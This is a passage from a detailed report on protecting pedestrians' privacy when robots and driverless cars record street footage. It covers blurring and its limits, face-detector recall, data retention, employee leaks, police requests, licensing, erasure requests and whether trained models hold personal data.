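| Keeping only poses or labels | Appearance and surroundings | The chance to label the scene again later |
| Simulation | Everyone, if no real recordings go into it | Behaviour that nobody thought to program |
| Training on the robot | Images, which stay on the machine | The engineers' view of the data |

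### Resolution at the sensor

If a camera never captures a clear picture of a face, no such picture can leak. The detail a camera captures depends on distance as well as resolution. A face that is 32 pixels wide at five metres is 8 pixels wide at twenty metres and 160 at one metre. A robot could therefore keep facial detail roughly constant by lowering its camera's resolution as people come closer.

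Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) proposed such a rule in *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, after two online surveys. In a survey of 62 people, 66 per cent would not let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces, and 78 per cent were uncomfortable with a robot capturing clear images of private information. They preferred a camera that captures low-resolution images to software that lowers the resolution afterwards. For faces and identity cards, most answers gave a maximum resolution of 32 by 32 pixels or less for basic protection, and a preferred maximum of 16 by 16 or less.

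Another 149 people judged still images from a real robot's trips past faces, passports, credit cards and private chats. When the robot was more than three metres away, they most often chose 32 by 32 pixels as the resolution at which an image contained no private information. At about one metre, they most often chose 16 by 16.

The 66 per cent figure concerns private spaces, so it does not show how many pedestrians would object on a shopping street, where they expect others to see them. The participants were also young, about 27 on average, and none of them met the robot. But their preference for coarse capture over later processing makes sense on a pavement too, because a pedestrian cannot check whether a company processed the picture.

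An image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 1,024 pixels, probably too few for a robot to find a kerb or read a traffic light. CMS recommends separate data paths for safety functions and for analysis, which could let the robot steer using sharp images that it discards at once and store only coarse ones.

The participants also considered depth images more private than colour ones, although LiDAR and other depth data can still reveal a person's gait. An operator can thin out this data by using software to merge all the points within each 20-centimetre cube. An adult then becomes a stack about nine cubes high and two or three wide, which is enough for a robot to steer around the person but not to measure a face. Saving one sweep a second instead of ten also removes most of the person's stride. However, the stored data may then lose a white cane or a dog's lead, both of which a robot should learn to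 notice. People are easier to remove from maps, because software can delete whatever moved between trips and keep the walls and kerbs.

### Processing on the robot and saving fewer clips

If the robot discards its images after steering, there are none for employees to browse, thieves to steal or police to request. But if it brakes for no apparent reason, nobody can check what its cameras showed. A ring buffer, which continually overwrites old footage unless a trigger saves it, helps with events that engineers anticipated, such as collisions and sudden stops. On its own it is a poor source of training data, because footage of those events does not represent how people usually walk.

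To train robots on ordinary behaviour, a company could save a small random sample of encounters, such as 1 per cent. This keeps the other 99 per cent out of storage, even if the company's blurring software is bad. To check whether a larger sample would improve performance, the company can train one model on the whole sample and another on half of it. If the two perform about equally well, the company has little reason to collect more.

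### Blurring before storage

A company that says it blurs its data may mean only the data it publishes. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) describes a collection of Indian traffic images in which the organisers blurred faces and number plates only after people had labelled the vehicles in the original pictures. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) describes a fleet of robots whose head and hand cameras recorded bystanders. The team ran a person detector on all the videos and blurred 8.6 per cent of them for public release. It trained its own model on a separate internal collection. A pedestrian's face can therefore be blurred in the public version even though employees have seen it and a model has been trained on it.

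Blurring on the robot avoids this but takes computing power. The face detector in the current version of Meta's *EgoBlur*, free software that blurs faces and number plates, needs about 21 milliseconds for a two-megapixel picture on a graphics processor and 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. A camera taking 30 pictures a second produces one every 33 milliseconds, so a graphics processor could keep up with one camera but not six. A robot could instead blur only the clips it saves, while it charges, but it would then carry the unblurred originals for hours.

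The type of blur matters too. The usual one, Gaussian blur, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which spreads the information out without deleting all of it. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) partly reversed it by searching for a picture that would produce the same blurred result. On lightly blurred number plates, reading software recognised 35 per cent of the characters before the reversal and 88 per cent afterwards. With a stronger blur, the figure rose from 26 to 60 per cent. Dividing the plate into a grid of four by four uniform blocks worked much better, since the software recognised 24.6 per cent both before and after the attempted reversal.

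The attack assumed that the attacker knew the exact blurring program and its settings. This is a strong assumption, although some datasets are published with their code. Mahloujifar and colleagues measured success on digits and number plates because identifying real people would have been unethical, so there is no success rate for faces. Even so, a company that does not need the blurred pixels is safer using coarse blocks or a solid patch.

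Some systems deliberately make masking reversible. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes smart glasses that mask people before storage and keep encrypted copies of the masked areas, so that a trusted third party can release the key for a bystander who later agrees to appear. As long as the key exists, however, the stored data are only pseudonymised, not anonymised.

### How many faces detectors miss

Blurring protects only the faces that the software finds. The share it finds is called recall, and it varies with the footage. *EgoBlur* (Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first version of Meta's software, reported a recall for faces of 99.8 per cent on videos of people facing a camera and 93.8 per cent on colour video from Meta's research glasses. For number plates, filmed in Meta's own car parks, recall was 98.2 to 99.2 per cent.

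In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) tested the same software, EgoBlur, on pictures from a car and from a small vehicle on a bicycle lane. They counted a face as protected only if the blur covered at least 80 per cent of its marked area. At its default setting, EgoBlur protected 42.7 per cent of the faces and 40.7 per cent of the plates.

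RetinaFace, another widely used face detector, shows the same pattern. The table compares the two.

| Software | Footage | Faces found or protected |
|---|---|---|
| EgoBlur | People facing a camera | 99.8% |
| EgoBlur | Research glasses, colour | 93.8% |
| EgoBlur | Research glasses, faces only partly in the picture | 43.0% |
| EgoBlur | Street and bicycle lane | 42.7% |
| RetinaFace | Head-worn camera, 150 typical pictures | Over 99% |
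| RetinaFace | The same project's most difficult sessions | Over 87% |
| RetinaFace | Workplaces, filmed from a hat | 25.1% |

The figures for typical and difficult head-camera footage come from *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024). Quoting only the figure for typical footage would be misleading, even though it is accurate. Low figures often result from faces being seen from above, in profile, behind glass or half outside the picture. *EgoEMS* (2025), a set of recordings of emergency medical work, added a second detection and tracking stage because EgoBlur could miss faces that were partly hidden or turned sideways. A delivery robot films people from below, at about waist height, so its makers should not assume that results from cameras worn on glasses or hats will apply.

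The software's settings explain some of the rest. By default, EgoBlur blurs an area only if it rates it very likely to be a face. In Buettner and colleagues' test, this setting produced just three false alarms in 300 pictures. A more lenient setting increased the share of protected faces to 59.9 per cent but produced 148 false alarms. For pedestrians, the extra protection is worth the false alarms, which only blur things that aren't faces, such as a patch of wall.

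For a robot developer, a false alarm from a face detector can be a bigger problem than a missed face. *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) released 10,000 hours of video from workers in 11 countries who wore hats with six cameras, so that robots could learn from their hands. False alarms often blurred those hands. The team could have found 87.7 per cent of the faces but chose a setting that found 77.3 per cent, because it raised a quarter as many false alarms. Their software then follows each detected face forwards and backwards through the video and blurs it in frames where the detector missed it.

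Buettner and colleagues' own method did better, protecting 97.1 per cent of the faces and 93.4 per cent of the plates. It searches enlarged sections of each vehicle for plates and passengers, and estimates from a person's body which way their head is turned. They had tuned it on these recordings, which gave it an advantage over EgoBlur, but it did equally well on a public dataset reserved for testing. It takes about three seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card, which is much too slow for a robot that blurs images as it drives.

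### What 99 per cent means for a fleet

Suppose a company runs 200 robots for eight hours a day, and each robot meets 120 people an hour. The fleet would have 192,000 encounters a day. If a camera takes 50 pictures of each person's face, the fleet would record 9.6 million face images daily. A face detector with a recall of 99 per cent would leave 96,000 of them unblurred.

The number of people this exposes depends on how the misses are distributed. If each picture has an independent 1 per cent chance of a miss, the detector finds the face in all 50 pictures in 60.5 per cent of encounters (0.99 to the power of 50). In the other 39.5 per cent, nearly 76,000 encounters a day, at least one picture shows the face. If the detector instead finds some people every time and misses others every time, only 1 per cent of encounters are affected, or 1,920 a day, but each of these people is exposed in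 all 50 pictures.

Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Consecutive pictures look much alike, so a detector that misses a face in deep shadow will probably miss it again a moment later, though it may find the face once the person steps into the light. Following faces from picture to picture works well for correcting isolated misses but doesn't help when the detector never finds a person at all.

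Detectors could also keep missing the same groups of people every day. *The Visual Experience Dataset* found that most of the detectors it compared did worse on children and on people who are not white. Raina and colleagues found differences of less than one percentage point between skin tones, but they used videos where people faced the camera.

If the company saves a random 1 per cent of encounters, it keeps 1,920 a day, of which about 19 to 758 contain an unblurred picture. This cuts the number of encounters with an unblurred picture a hundredfold, however the misses are distributed. It would be very hard to get the same reduction from a better detector. If misses are independent, the detector would have to find 99.98 per cent of faces even to cut the affected share from 39.5 to 1 per cent.

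Saving less also makes careful blurring and manual checks practical. At three seconds per picture, with one person in each, Buettner and colleagues' method would need 333 graphics cards running nonstop to process everything the fleet's cameras see. A day's 1 per cent sample would take one card 80 hours, so four cards could keep up. According to *Ego4D* (2021), a large collection of video from head-worn cameras, removing identifying details from 500 hours of video took 780 hours of human work. At that rate, the fleet's 1,600 hours a day would keep 312 people busy full-time. If each encounter lasts five seconds, the sample would be less than three hours of video, which one person could check in about four hours.

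A quoted accuracy of 99 per cent for hiding faces usually refers to faces in single pictures. A pedestrian is exposed if any one picture shows their face, so the figure does not measure their risk over a whole encounter. It also depends on the camera, the setting and the choice of test pictures. A company should ask its supplier for the share of encounters in which at least one picture shows a face, or measure this itself on footage from its own robots. If reviewers check 300 random encounters and find no exposed face, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true share is below 1 per cent.

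### What blurring costs the model

Uber and South Korean developers argue that models need unblurred faces. The evidence so far suggests that this depends on what the model has to learn. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) trained models on altered pictures and tested them on the originals. On street scenes, blurring faces hardly affected how well a model outlined people, and the score fell only from 35.0 to 34.9. Blurring whole bodies reduced it to 2.1, because the model no longer learned what a person looks like. Faces mattered so little partly because many people were small in the picture or turned away, and software could detect a face on only about a quarter of them all.

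In the same study, face blurring did more harm when the model had to locate eyes, ears and joints, lowering its score from 65.2 to 53.5. The losses were smaller in more recent tests by Mahloujifar and colleagues. Blurring faces lowered scores by 0.9 percentage points in image classification and 1.8 points in a detailed body-pose task. Replacing each face with a single block of its average colour lowered them by 0.5 and 2.3 points, respectively.

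Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, recorded robot arms working next to people, for example sorting waste at the same table or putting bread in the container that a person pointed to. They trained one model on the original video and another on the same video with faces blurred, then tested each model 20 times on each of six tasks. The models' results on a task never differed by more than one attempt in 20, and any difference favored the model trained on blurred video. Twenty attempts are too few to detect a small loss in performance from blurring, but these results make a large loss unlikely.

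The people in these videos were about ten employees who had agreed to take part, and the robots stood at tables. The result doesn't settle whether a driverless car needs to see a pedestrian glance at it from the kerb. Blurring does make head direction harder to detect. Buettner and colleagues ran pose software on street pictures before and after blurring the heads. The positions it gave for eyes, ears and nose in the blurred pictures scored 22.1 out of 100 for agreement with those it gave in the originals. So Uber is right that blurring hides cues, although these studies do not show how much those cues improve safety. A company that wants to keep faces for safety could test whether they help by filming a small consenting group before it films a city.

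### Recognising people without their faces

People whose faces are blurred remain recognisable because software can also compare clothing, build, hair, posture and gait. *Realistic Full-Body Anonymization with Surface-Guided GANs* (2022) reported that a recognition system still ranked the right person first in 82.1 per cent of cases after the researchers anonymised the faces in a pedestrian dataset. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) found that software using the whole body did better than face recognition, and that combining the two made the results slightly worse.

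Clothing mostly links pictures from the same day, while gait can link recordings made weeks apart. Robots are also meant to learn from some of these cues. Song and colleagues had their participants' permission to publish unblurred video because the model was to learn mainly from build, clothing and gestures. Its average success fell from 75.8 to 65.0 per cent when people wore colours it had not seen in training, and was 64.2 per cent with people of a different build. Hiding clothing and build may therefore reduce a model's success more than hiding faces does.

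People can be identified from the place and time of a recording without any software. Each robot in the example fleet meets two people a minute, so a man who knows to the minute when his colleague walked past one has about two people to choose from, and a green coat may be enough to tell them apart. The company can replace the exact time with "weekday morning" and cut clips that begin at somebody's front door, but shopfronts in the background still show where the robot was. Removing the exact location may also leave engineers unable to go back and correct a map.

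### Replacing faces and bodies

Software can replace a face with an invented one instead of blurring it, which gives a model something realistic to learn from. In Buettner and colleagues' street pictures, synthetic heads raised agreement on eyes, ears and nose from 22.1 to 69.7. They were slightly worse for privacy, as face recognition matched 6.2 per cent of the faces to the right original, compared with 4.0 per cent after blurring. Generating the heads added about four seconds per picture.

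A realistic replacement face does not guarantee privacy. Buettner and colleagues also rebuilt an older replacement method and found that face recognition still matched 64.9 per cent of the faces. The method had failed to detect some of them, but even among those it had replaced, 57.8 per cent were matched. Replacement can also make the training data less accurate. If the real pedestrian looked at the car but the invented face looks at a shop window, the model may learn the wrong cues for predicting who will stop at the kerb.

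Newer systems replace the whole person. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) removed people from video clips and generated different people performing the same actions. Recognition software matched 95 per cent of the original clips. After the replacement, software that compares faces matched 4.9 per cent, software that compares general appearance 24.5 per cent, and gait recognition 42.6 per cent. With 50 clips, guessing would succeed about 2 per cent of the time. Gait remains recognisable because the new person has to fit the old outline and make the same movements, and the clip is useful for training because of this match.

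Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026) faced a similar trade-off with clothing in *StablePrivacy*. Their system deliberately keeps some coarse features of the original in the new picture because this helps models trained on it. They acknowledge that the type and colour of clothing can remain recognisable, and that recognition systems use both.

Test results may also make these methods look safer than they are. *MIRAGE* warns that a recognition system trained on ordinary pictures may fail on altered ones, while one retrained on altered pictures succeeds. A company should therefore test its anonymisation against software trained on pictures altered the same way, since a determined attacker would use such software.

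Replacing people's bodies with synthetic ones used to damage training badly. In Hukkelås and Lindseth's street scenes, models trained on synthetic bodies scored between 20.3 and 21.5, compared with 35.0 for models trained on the originals. A year later, *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) used a newer image generator and found no loss in detecting people. Detection is an easy case, though, because the model only has to recognise that a person is there, not predict what they are about to do.

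### Keeping only poses, paths or labels

A company can also extract the information it needs and discard the picture. *Point Policy* (2025) taught a robot arm from videos of people by reducing each video to the movements of key points on the hand and the object. Its success rate across eight tasks was 75 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. This shows that a robot can learn a skill from people without a model training on pictures of them. The people in the videos were demonstrating tasks, however, so the result does not establish that key points are enough for learning how crowds move.

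Storing 17 body points for a pedestrian in 50 pictures, as pairs of coordinates, takes 1,700 numbers. They contain no face, coat or street, but they still describe how the person walks, so somebody with another recording of the same person might match the two. A box around the pedestrian takes only 200 numbers, reveals much less, and is enough for learning how much room people leave around a robot. A model meant to recognise when someone is about to turn probably needs the body points, or at least the direction of the head.

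The main drawback of discarding pictures is that engineers cannot go back to them. If they realise after six months that they should have marked pushchairs separately, they cannot relabel the pictures, nor can they check them for the extraction software's mistakes. Discarding pictures also rules out plans like Coco's to pretrain on ordinary street video. A sensible compromise is to keep a small sample of blurred pictures for checking the labels, and only paths for everyone else.

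### Simulation and training on the robot

Simulated pedestrians have no privacy to lose, and a developer can make a thousand of them step off the kerb in one night. But they behave only as somebody programmed them to, or as a model learned from real people. Stored paths can help, because a simulator can apply a real pedestrian's route and speed to an invented body on an invented street. If the street comes from robot video, the developer can remove the people from it first, since the simulator needs only the buildings and the pavement.

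Federated learning trains a shared model while keeping the images on the robots that took them. Each robot stores its images during the day. At night, while it charges, it calculates how the model's parameters should change to fit those images better, sends only these changes to a server and deletes the images. The server averages the changes from all the robots and returns an improved model.

The method suits tasks in which the robot can find out the right answer without a person labelling the images. For example, it can predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, then watch where they go. The method is much less suitable when someone has to outline people in the images by hand, because they would have to see the images. It also makes faults hard to trace, since engineers can see that the model has become worse but not which images caused it. The robot should encrypt its images until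 it deletes them, in case someone steals the robot.

Attackers can sometimes reconstruct parts of the training images from the changes that the robots send. The company can make this harder by combining the changes from many robots before anyone can read them. It can also limit how much a single example influences the model and add random noise during training. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe this as a way to ensure that one person's presence barely affects the result. The noise mostly obscures rare examples. If only one person on a route uses a wheelchair, hiding them in the data may also stop the robot from learning to give them room.

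A company that never uploads a picture may still have obligations under European law. CMS notes that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. If someone can extract personal data from its parameters, the GDPR applies to the model itself.

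## Handling footage after collection

A company that saves only 1 per cent of its robots' encounters still builds up an archive. At that rate, the example fleet of 200 robots would save recordings of 1,920 encounters a day. If the company deleted each recording after 90 days, it would hold about 173,000 at any time. If it kept each one for 15 years, it would end up with about 10.5 million recordings that employees could browse, thieves could steal and police could demand.

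### How long to keep each kind of recording

MOIA, a Volkswagen company, and the British developer Wayve have set a 15-year limit on keeping video from their test cars. In MOIA's *Privacy Policy on Video Data Recording in the Context of Test Drives*, last updated in June 2026, they also explain why they don't generally blur people. They argue that software trained on pixelated people would fail to recognise real ones. Hukkelås and Lindseth's tests support this for blurred bodies, but hardly for blurred faces. Like Uber, the companies also argue that faces help software predict what a pedestrian intends to do. That is a reason to keep some pictures unblurred, but not a reason to keep them for 15 years.

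Knightscope, the security robot maker, limits storage of raw video on the robot to 30 days. Clips linked to an alert last as long as the customer's contract, which could be many years if the customer keeps renewing.

Separate retention limits make sense because a crash clip and a training clip serve different purposes. CMS recommends a retention matrix, a table showing how long to keep each class of data. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Data Privacy*, a British transport research report, recommends that operators also record whether each type of data may identify people, and show the regulator this record on request. The periods below are examples, and local law may require different ones.

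| Recording | Example period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Images used only for steering | Under a second | The robot needs them only until it has moved |
| Ring buffer | 30 seconds | Long enough to show what led to a collision |
| Clip of a collision with a person | Until the deadline for legal claims, often two or three years | The injured person may need it as much as the company |
| Clip of damage to the robot | 60 days, unless somebody reports a crime or makes a claim | Time to decide whether to act |
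| Full sensor log | 14 days | Time to notice a fault and copy the relevant minutes |
| Unblurred clip awaiting labels | 30 days | Without a deadline, the queue becomes an archive |
| Blurred training clip | One year, renewable if tests show that models still need it | Renewal makes somebody check |
| Paths and boxes without images | Three years | They reveal much less, and engineers can use them to compare models |
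| Record of who opened which clip | Four years | Misuse may come to light late |

Software has to enforce these deadlines. A company can attach an expiry date to each file and make every copy inherit it, including those in backups and at labelling firms. However, CMS points out that European rules on AI logging and product liability give companies reasons, and sometimes obligations, to keep evidence. When someone makes a legal claim, the company should exempt only the relevant clip from deletion, not the whole day's log, or it could end up keeping most of its recordings, as Baltimore's surveillance contractor did.

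### Who may watch the recordings

Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla employees and reported in April 2023 that groups of employees had shared clips from customers' cars on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One clip showed a naked man walking up to a car, and another showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla had assured customers that camera recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where the car had been filming. Reuters did not obtain the clips and could not establish how common the sharing was. Some former employees said they had seen colleagues share clips only for work.

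The robot vacuum maker iRobot had signed agreements with the people who tested its development machines at home. In 2022 MIT Technology Review obtained 15 pictures that these machines had taken, including one of a woman on a toilet and one of a child whose face was visible. iRobot had sent the pictures to Scale AI, a labelling company, and contract workers in Venezuela had posted them in private online groups. Scale AI had received more than two million images from iRobot, so the known leak involved fewer than one in 100,000. That low rate did not lessen the harm to the woman, who had agreed to test a product but not to have strangers see the picture.

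Encryption would not have helped in either case, because the people who shared the pictures had legitimate access to them. A company can limit what such people are able to share by showing them less. A labeller who outlines pushchairs needs only the part of the picture with the pushchair in it, not the street name or the time. If the company distributes clips at random, no labeller can follow one person down a street. Blocking downloads doesn't stop anyone from photographing the screen, but a faint code on each image can identify the viewer who leaked it.

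Managers also need to check whether anyone is opening clips without a work reason. Knightscope keeps its audit logs for at least a year. The earliest sharing of clips at Tesla became public about four years after it happened, so logs kept for only a year would not have helped investigate it.

### When police want footage

American police can obtain footage with a warrant or a subpoena, or because the company chooses to hand it over. For a warrant, they must convince a judge that they have probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also specify what they may take. A subpoena is a formal demand for evidence that doesn't require probable cause. Prosecutors and grand juries can often issue one without a judge's approval, though the company can ask a court to narrow or cancel it. If the company hands over footage voluntarily, nobody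 outside the company and the police reviews the disclosure.

Serve used two of these routes in a single case, after two men tried to steal one of its robots in Hollywood in February 2023. According to 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*, the robot's remote driver emailed video to the Los Angeles police in March, and the company uploaded footage in July in response to a subpoena. 404 Media calls the March email proactive. Serve replied that the police had asked for the video before the company deleted it, but if they asked without a legal order, the handover was still voluntary.

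Serve Robotics gave footage to the Los Angeles police after two men tried to steal one of its robots, and a court convicted the men. It is hard to object to a company reporting the attempted theft of its own robot. The police said that robot companies supply footage only when they are victims of a crime, as Quintana (2023) reported in *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”*. The surveillance expert Chris Gilliard raised a harder case with 404 Media, wondering whether Serve would refuse if the police asked it to watch a particular area.

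Serve Robotics now promises to release robot recordings only in response to valid legal process, and to take reasonable steps to notify the people affected when the law allows. The company will rarely be able to notify bystanders, because it doesn't know who they are. A more general clause in the same notice also allows it to share information to protect its rights, property or safety, which could cover another email like the one in March.

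Waymo told Gizmodo that it gives police nothing without a valid legal request, usually "a warrant, subpoena, or court order". The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company said it generally required a warrant or court order. The difference matters to bystanders because only the later statement seems to rule out most subpoenas.

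TechSpot's *Robotaxis are quietly recording everything, and police are using the footage* describes warrants and subpoenas that police have used since 2023 to seek video from Waymo and other driverless fleets in San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reports that police have also asked for footage from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed. It also describes how the Los Angeles police put a Waymo clip of a hit-and-run on YouTube to find the driver. A company can't control what happens to a clip once police have it, so before handing one over it should ask whether it may blur everyone who is irrelevant to the investigation.

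Strict policies on sharing footage can hinder police investigations. The Phoenix Focal found that 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes reported to police in the Phoenix area between September 2020 and December 2024 were hit-and-runs. In several cases, officers repeatedly asked Waymo for video, never received it and stopped investigating. Two outside experts suspected that the company wanted to hide its own cars' mistakes, but offered no evidence. The officers could have applied for warrants, which take more work but let a judge decide whether the police should get the video.

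A policy on answering requests does not cover cases where the company contacts the police itself. In July 2026 Waymo alerted police in San Mateo, California, about two 15-year-old passengers who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from the car, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026). An operator should state in advance which events justify such a call, such as an immediate danger to someone's life.

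Published figures show little about how often governments request Waymo's footage or how often the company hands it over. Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80 per cent of cases. Michigan Public reports that this total includes requests to Waymo, but Google does not list them separately, so their number can't be determined from the total. A useful report would separate warrants, subpoenas and voluntary disclosures, and give the number of street clips Waymo handed over.

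Deleting footage limits disclosure more reliably than promising to resist legal demands for it. In April 2026, police served Waymo with a warrant after a thief used one of its cars to leave a San Francisco yoga studio. By then the company had deleted the video from inside the car, and the faces in the outside video were blurred, according to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026). It is unclear whether Waymo blurs faces before storing video or only before releasing it. If it blurs them only before release, a court could order it to hand over the originals.

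### Licensing footage and selling the company

Each licence makes it harder to delete footage later, because copies stay in circulation, as they did with DukeMTMC. A licence should therefore specify which models the buyer may train, prohibit resale and set a date for destroying the files. It should also ban attempts to identify people, as Uber's contracts with its partners do. The company needs to record which clips it gave to whom. In the EU, if the company erases someone's data at their request, it must tell every recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

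A company could instead keep the files on its own servers and let the developer train a model there. The developer would receive the model but no images, so there would be no copies to recall. However, its engineers would find it harder to trace faults because they could not freely look through the images.

Footage can also pass to another company without a licence. Five, a British driverless-car developer in the Bosch group, collected street footage until summer 2023. It still uses the footage and may share it with other companies in the group. The policies of Waymo and Serve allow them to transfer personal information in a merger or sale, and Serve's also mentions bankruptcy. Footage of someone filmed by a start-up can therefore end up in the archive of a company they have never encountered. A company that has promised to delete video after a year should make any buyer keep that promise.

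### Finding one bystander in the archive

MOIA and Wayve say they cannot search their databases for a particular person or vehicle, so someone who wants to see footage of themselves and have it deleted would have to give the company the place and time of the recording. They might also have to describe distinctive features or send a photograph.

A more precise time also protects other people's privacy. In the example fleet, an employee would have to look at about two people if the woman knew the exact minute, but sixty if she knew only the half-hour, and 59 of those sixty had not asked to be examined.

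Under Article 11 of the GDPR, companies such as IAV do not have to collect extra data just to answer requests. If the company can show that it cannot identify the woman, her rights to access, correction and erasure do not apply unless she supplies details that let it identify her. The company still needs a legal basis for keeping the clip and must still delete it on time. Article 11 does not suspend her right to object, but in practice the company has to find the clip before it can act on an objection.

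Under this rule, a company could benefit from keeping its footage disorganised. But developers increasingly search their own footage by description to find rare training examples. A company that can find every umbrella filmed in the rain can hardly claim that it cannot look for a person in a green coat outside a particular chemist's.

The company could ask requesters to describe their clothes and then send only the part of the picture that shows them, to keep a stalker from obtaining a copy of the footage. Waymo sends British requesters a blurred clip, which protects the other people in it, but requesters cannot check how clearly they appear in the stored version.

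A company that keeps footage only briefly may delete a clip before anyone reads a request about it. Waymo warns that replies may take up to 30 days, and Serve allows 30 days, or 45 for complex requests. A company that deletes logs after two weeks should preserve the clip from the day the request arrives until it has answered, then delete it.

MOIA and Wayve also accept objections on the spot. If a passer-by tells the driver of a test car that they object to being recorded, the driver has to write the objection down and forward it for review, but cannot delete anything. A driverless robot could have a button that marks the last minute of video for review, so the person would not have to remember the time or give a name.

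### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Deleting a passer-by's clip does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, or obtain it, even by accident, through queries. The developer has to consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and should be able to show regulators how it tested the model against attacks.

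Whether a trained model reveals the people in its training data depends partly on what it produces. A pedestrian detector produces boxes and a steering model produces movements, so neither is likely to show anyone a face in normal use, but an image generator can. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on 350,000 of the most frequently repeated pictures in its training set. They gave it the original captions, generated 500 images for each and found 94 close copies. More than half of these showed a recognisable person.

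That is a tiny share of the pictures, and the researchers had chosen the ones most likely to leak. But repetition, the main cause of leaks, is common in robot footage. A street vendor who stands on the same corner every day may appear in thousands of nearly identical clips, while a tourist appears in one. Removing near-duplicates before training would protect the vendor and save computing time.

Studies have also found copied training material in the output of video generators, and models trained on small collections seem especially prone to it. This matters for driving because some developers now train world models that generate street scenes. Wayve trained an early one, GAIA-1, on about 4,700 hours of driving in London. Researchers have published much less about extracting images from driving models than from general image generators, so a company should test its own model. It can prompt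 the model with the start of a training clip and check whether the output reproduces the people who appear next in that clip.

Someone with the model's parameters can try more attacks than someone who only sees its output. In 2022 Niv Haim and colleagues reconstructed recognisable training pictures from the parameters of small image classifiers, which shows that a model can store pictures even if it only outputs a yes or no. Those classifiers had learned from only a few hundred pictures, so the same attack may not work on a large navigation model.

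An attacker who already has a picture of someone may also be able to work out whether the developer trained a model on it. If the model was trained only on footage from a cancer hospital, this could reveal that the person had been there, but it would reveal little if the footage came from pavements across a whole city.

### Removing one person's influence

The most reliable way to remove a person from a model is to retrain it from scratch without their clips. Because this is expensive, *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining their answers. If a person's clip is in one of 50 parts, the company has to retrain only the model for that part. However, each model learns from less data, which can make the combined answers less accurate. The saving also shrinks quickly as requests arrive, since 100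 deletions scattered at random would affect about 43 of the 50 parts.

Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the clip. They are faster, but success is hard to prove, because a stronger attack may find traces that the developer's own test missed. Removing one person's data can also expose someone else's. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that removing the training examples most vulnerable to such attacks made other, previously safe examples vulnerable.

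The woman may also appear in clips that nobody linked to her request, and removing those would require recognising her. For a navigation model that produces no pictures, the company can reasonably delete her clip at once and leave it out the next time it trains from scratch, provided it sets a date for that retraining. If a model reproduces her face, the company should withdraw the model.

### Orders to delete a model

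The European Data Protection Board says that regulators may order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the data concerned or, in some cases, the model itself.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has obtained such orders in settlements, including the one with Ring. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed to delete face recognition models built with its users' photos. The Commission had alleged that the company misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete pictures from its shops' face recognition system, along with any algorithms developed from them. The Commission had alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

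Of these cases, Rite Aid's is the most similar to recording passers-by with a robot, because shoppers had not signed up for face recognition. However, none of the cases concerned training a navigation model on street video. Because the companies settled, no court had to decide whether the Commission could force a company to destroy a model.

A developer can limit how much it has to discard by recording which clips went into each version of a model. If a deletion order covers footage from one hospital, the developer can go back to the last version trained before that footage arrived and continue training from there. Without such records, it may have to discard every model it cannot prove was trained without the footage.
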